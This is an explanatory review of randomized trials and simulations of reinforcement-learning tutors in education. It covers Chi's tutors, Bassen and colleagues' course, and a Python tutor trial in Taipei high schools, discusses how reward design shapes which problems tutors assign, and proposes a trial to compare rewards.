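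Riedmann, Schäper and Lugrin reviewed 89 papers published between 2000 and 2024 on reinforcement learning in education. They concluded that the method shows promise for improving learning and engagement, but they found methodological problems and called for more large-scale tests with real users instead of simulated data.

### Tutors trained on learning gains

Min Chi, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, and her colleagues have run many trials with tutors typically rewarded for learning gains. In much of this work, the order of the content is fixed, and the tutor decides whether the student should solve each problem or study a worked example, which shows the full solution. These tutors can't learn to assign only easy problems, whatever their reward, because they don't choose the problems.

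In 2010, Chi and colleagues published an experiment that came unusually close to isolating the effect of the reward. They used a physics tutor that decided at each step whether to tell students the answer or ask for it. They trained one policy to maximize learning gains and another to minimize them, and kept the content the same. Students learned more with the first policy.

The comparison is good evidence that a tutor's small decisions can affect learning, and that training on gains can improve those decisions. But the second policy was deliberately bad, so some or all of the difference may come from the harm it did. We also can't tell from the experiment whether a reward for gains works better than a reward for correct answers.

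In 2016, Shen and Chi examined the timing of rewards in a tutor for logic proofs. They trained some policies on immediate rewards, which arrive during the lesson, and others on delayed rewards, which arrive at the end. Overall, the policies did not significantly outperform random choice. Students who worked quickly at the start learned about equally well under every policy, but how well slower students learned depended on which policy they got.

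Chung and colleagues include seven trials by Chi's group in their summary of earlier research. All of the participants were undergraduates.

| Year | Students | Compared with | Significantly better test scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 106 | Random choice | No |
| 2017 | 153 | Random choice | Yes |
| 2018 | 77 | Random choice | Only for students with low initial knowledge |
| 2018 | 105 | Random choice | No |
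| 2018 | 181 | Random choice | Yes |
| 2022 | 180 | Random choice | Yes |
| 2024 | 212 | Problems of rising difficulty | No |

Random choice is a more reasonable comparison here than it is for choosing topics, since both worked examples and problems can help students learn. But it doesn't follow the well-supported advice to give beginners worked examples first and problems later. The only trial in the table that compared against a sensible fixed order found no significant benefit.

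Ruan, Brunskill and colleagues also found larger benefits for weaker students in a 2023 study. Their tutor taught the concept of volume through a story and learned what kind of support to give. It helped students with the lowest pre-test scores the most, both in the original group and in a second group from a different population. This may be because stronger students can learn the material with almost any support, so the tutor's decisions affect them less.

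### A reward for test improvement in an online course

In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020) rewarded a tutor directly for improvement on a test. The tutor taught a short linear algebra course with 12 activities and a six-problem test that learners took before and after. After each activity, the tutor could assign any activity the learner hadn't done yet or end the course by giving the final test.

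Over a whole course, the reward adds up to

1 + (test problems the learner newly gets right) − 0.2 × (activities assigned).

The tutor receives no extra reward when learners do well on the activities themselves, so an easy activity is worth assigning only if it improves the final test score. With a cost of 0.2, an activity has to help at least one learner in five get one more test problem right. (During the course, the program also gives the tutor a temporary point for each activity and takes these points back at the end. This encouraged it to try longer courses while it was learning.)

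The reward counts only problems that a learner got wrong on the first test and right on the second. If a learner gets a problem right at first and wrong later, the reward does not fall. Bassen and colleagues chose this design to ignore lucky guesses on the first test and careless mistakes on the second, and it helped the tutor learn faster in simulations. But a course that clears up two problems and confuses the learner about two others gets the same reward as one that only clears up two.

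The researchers used simulated learners to design the system, but the tutor learned its policy from real learners as they took the course. The researchers randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to the tutor, a fixed sequence of activities, or a version in which learners chose their own activities.

Among people who finished the course, those with the tutor improved more than those with the fixed sequence (p < 0.05) and did fewer activities (p < 0.01). They improved about as much as people who chose their own activities, again with fewer activities. The tutor group also had a lower dropout rate than the self-directed group (p < 0.05), which complicates the comparison because the people who finished may have differed between the two groups.

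The reward therefore seems to have worked as the designers intended, producing good test results with less work. Chung and colleagues list the trial as finding significantly better test scores than self-directed study, but Bassen and colleagues claim only similar gains with fewer activities. Unlike the fixed sequence, the tutor could also skip activities and end the course early, so a different reward might have produced some of the same reduction in work.

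### The Python course in Taipei

The most informative trial for this question is the test of Chung and colleagues' Python tutor in ten Taipei high schools in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned students in the five-month course either to practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard, or to the tutor, which chose each problem's difficulty. Both groups watched the same lectures and could ask the same chatbot for help. Each of the ten modules had 40 problems, and homework usually required about 15 of them. To make the groups more comparable, everyone had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module.

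#### What the tutor was trained to do

The tutor was rewarded for matching the researchers' schedule rather than for learning gains or exam scores. The schedule calls for harder problems as the student's estimated skill improves. Chung and colleagues considered rewarding mastery but worried that this would ignore whether students stayed engaged and found the problems suitably challenging.

The schedule depends on the gap between the number of meaningful attempts a student needs now and the fewest they will eventually need. In the tutor's model, each problem shrinks this gap:

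new gap = old gap × e^(−τ(1.2 + a)),

where τ is the student's learning speed and a is the difficulty of the problem, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. For a slow learner with τ = 0.1, an easy problem closes about 11% of the gap and a very hard one closes about 34%. The tutor starts with a range of possible values for the student's learning speed and for their initial and eventual skill. As the student solves problems, it gives more weight to the values that best predict their attempts. To choose a difficulty, it simulates the next ten problems many times and picks the level that leads to the highest expected reward.

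The tutor relies less on chatbot conversations than the trial's emphasis on them might suggest. A language model scores each conversation's quality, and the tutor combines this score with other information from earlier modules to predict whether a student will learn quickly or slowly. It then updates its estimates from the number of meaningful attempts. In a simulation based on a pilot study, leaving the information that language models had extracted out of the initial prediction lowered the tutor's average reward only from 0.942 to 0.935.

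#### The effect on the exam

At the end of the course, students took a two-hour handwritten exam without digital devices. Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those with the fixed sequence averaged about 31.8 points out of 100, and those with the tutor averaged about 35.5. After adjusting for students' backgrounds, schools and grade levels, the difference was 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28.

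Chung and colleagues compare the gain to six to nine months of schooling, using estimates that students in high-performing countries improve by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations a year. But those estimates aren't for programming courses, so the difference in exam points is easier to interpret.

The result also depends somewhat on which students the analysis includes. Of the 1,047 who enrolled, the researchers excluded 94 who didn't take the exam and 29 flagged for cheating, as they had planned before the trial. They also excluded 154 seniors, who had good reason to benefit less because they were on an accelerated schedule and didn't get the adaptive tutor until a month into the course. With seniors included, the overall estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.12 standard deviations and is no longer significant at the 5% level. Nearly equal shares of the two groups were missing from the main analysis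 (26.7% with the fixed sequence and 26.2% with the tutor), so unequal dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing (0.008). The difference is suggestive but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066). It fits the pattern in the trials by Chi's group and by Ruan and colleagues.

#### Did students gain from adaptation or from harder problems?

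Students with the tutor spent more time on the problems and made more attempts than those with the fixed sequence, though they didn't complete more problems. A statistical analysis linked nearly all of the exam gain to this extra time and effort. Chung and colleagues conclude that adapting the problems kept students engaged, but caution that the analysis can't prove this because students weren't randomly assigned to spend more time.

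The students may have made more attempts simply because the tutor gave them harder problems on average. In the tutor's own model, a student at a given skill level needs four times as many attempts on a very hard problem as on an easy one, so we would expect more attempts even if the students were no more motivated.

The researchers tried to rule out this explanation with data from the pilot study, where some students got problems of random difficulty. Among 28 students, an average difficulty one level higher was associated with an exam score 0.417 standard deviations higher, but the estimate was not statistically significant. With so few students, this is weak evidence against an effect of difficulty. If the estimate were correct, raising the average difficulty by a little over a third of a level would produce the whole gain in the main trial.

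The differences between students are better evidence for adaptation. In the pilot, harder problems seemed to help mainly students who already knew some Python, whereas in the main trial beginners gained most. But a group of 28 students is too small to settle this either. A trial could test whether the gains came from adaptation or from harder problems by adding a third group that gets a fixed sequence of problems as hard, on average, as the tutor's.

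The trial shows that a tutor can improve exam scores without being rewarded directly for learning, as long as its reward follows a sensible schedule. It doesn't show that this reward is better than rewarding correct answers or learning gains, because no group had a tutor trained on either of those.

### Why the reward is hard to isolate

The tutors in these trials differed in what they could choose as well as in their rewards. Bassen and colleagues' tutor could skip activities, Chi's tutors chose between examples and problems, and the Taipei tutor chose a difficulty level. Schmucker and colleagues' tutor chose only what help to give after a wrong answer. A reward for correct answers is most dangerous when the tutor can keep assigning easy problems, and none of these tutors was completely free to do that.

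The comparison groups also differ. Beating a random choice of problems is easier than beating an expert's sequence. Chung and colleagues list a later trial by Clément and colleagues, with 265 second-graders, as finding significantly better test scores than an expert's sequence. Other trials compare a whole learning platform with ordinary teaching. A trial of the Eedi platform with 2,901 secondary students in the UK found better math scores, while a trial of the Doodle platform with about 1,900 children in Belize did not. We cannot separate the effect of choosing problems from the effect of the rest of the platform in either trial.

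Finally, the same reward can lead to different teaching depending on the tutor's model of how students learn. Putting different rewards into the Taipei tutor's model shows how closely the reward and the model are connected. Suppose a slow learner (τ = 0.1) needs four meaningful attempts to solve a standard problem at the start of a 15-problem module, and can eventually get down to two. The table gives the best sequence under each reward, ignoring the trial's minimum number of problems at each level.

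| Reward | Best sequence | Share of the gap closed | Expected attempts in the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest attempts | 15 easy | 83% | 39 |
| Matching the schedule | 5 easy, 2 medium, 2 hard, 6 very hard | 98% | 84 |
| Learning gains | 15 very hard | 99.8% | 122 |

A tutor rewarded for keeping attempts low settles on easy problems. One rewarded for gains goes to the opposite extreme and assigns very hard problems, because in the simulation a harder problem always teaches more, even to a complete beginner. Simulated students also never give up. A real beginner who had to start with 15 very hard problems might well learn less than one whose tutor followed the schedule, even though starting with those problems earns the highest reward for gains in the simulation.

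A version of this happened when Chung and colleagues trained a neural network in their simulation with essentially the same schedule-matching reward as the tutor. The network learned to assign only the hardest problems. The calculation above suggests that this is because always assigning very hard problems loses points at first, but in this model quickly raises the student's estimated skill to the level where the schedule calls for very hard problems anyway. For the slow learner in the table, this strategy earns 12.75 of the 15 available points. The researchers had to add a larger penalty for hard problems early in the module. The trial used the planning method described above instead of this network.

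Simulations make it easy to change only the reward, but their results depend on assumptions about learning that may be wrong. A student project at Stanford, which has not been peer-reviewed, also compared rewards in a single simulated tutor. Like the calculation above, it can't show which reward would help real students learn the most.

### A trial that could settle the question

To find out whether the reward matters, researchers would need to randomly assign students to tutors that differ only in their reward. One tutor could be rewarded for correct answers, another for staying near a target success rate, and a third for gains on separate test questions. All three would need the same problems, student model and training data. They would also need to be free to choose between easy and hard problems on several skills, since otherwise they could not collapse into assigning only easy ones.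 A fourth group, given a fixed sequence of problems chosen by an expert, would show whether any of the tutors improved on ordinary practice.

Before involving students, researchers should check that tutors with different rewards behave differently. In Schmucker and colleagues' offline comparison, three different rewards led to almost the same average ability across all the biology questions. If the tutors mostly make the same choices, even a large trial will find little difference between them.

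The main outcome should be a test that students take without help, covering every skill in the course, including those a tutor might have avoided. Students should take it again about a month later to see whether the gains last. Researchers should also keep practice time equal for some students, to compare how much they learn per hour, and let others stop when they like, to find out whether easy problems keep students practicing long enough to make up for teaching less.

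Such a trial would need about 700 students in each group, or about 2,800 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two tutors. Adjusting for students' backgrounds could reduce these numbers by about a quarter, if background explains as much of the variation in exam scores as it did in Taipei. But the difference between two rewards may well be smaller than the difference between a tutor and a fixed sequence. Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations would take about 1,570 students per group before adjustment.

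A trial could also add a rule, for half of the students with each tutor, that stops the tutor from assigning problems on skills the student has mastered. If students learned much less from the tutor rewarded for correct answers than from the other tutors when the rule was absent, but about as much when it was present, designers could keep the simple reward and rely on the rule. If students still learned less from that tutor with the rule, designers would have a strong reason to change the reward as well.

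The researchers would have to protect students whose tutor might slow their learning. They could limit the trial to a few weeks of an optional unit, stop it early if one group fell far behind, and afterwards teach every student the skills their tutor had left out.
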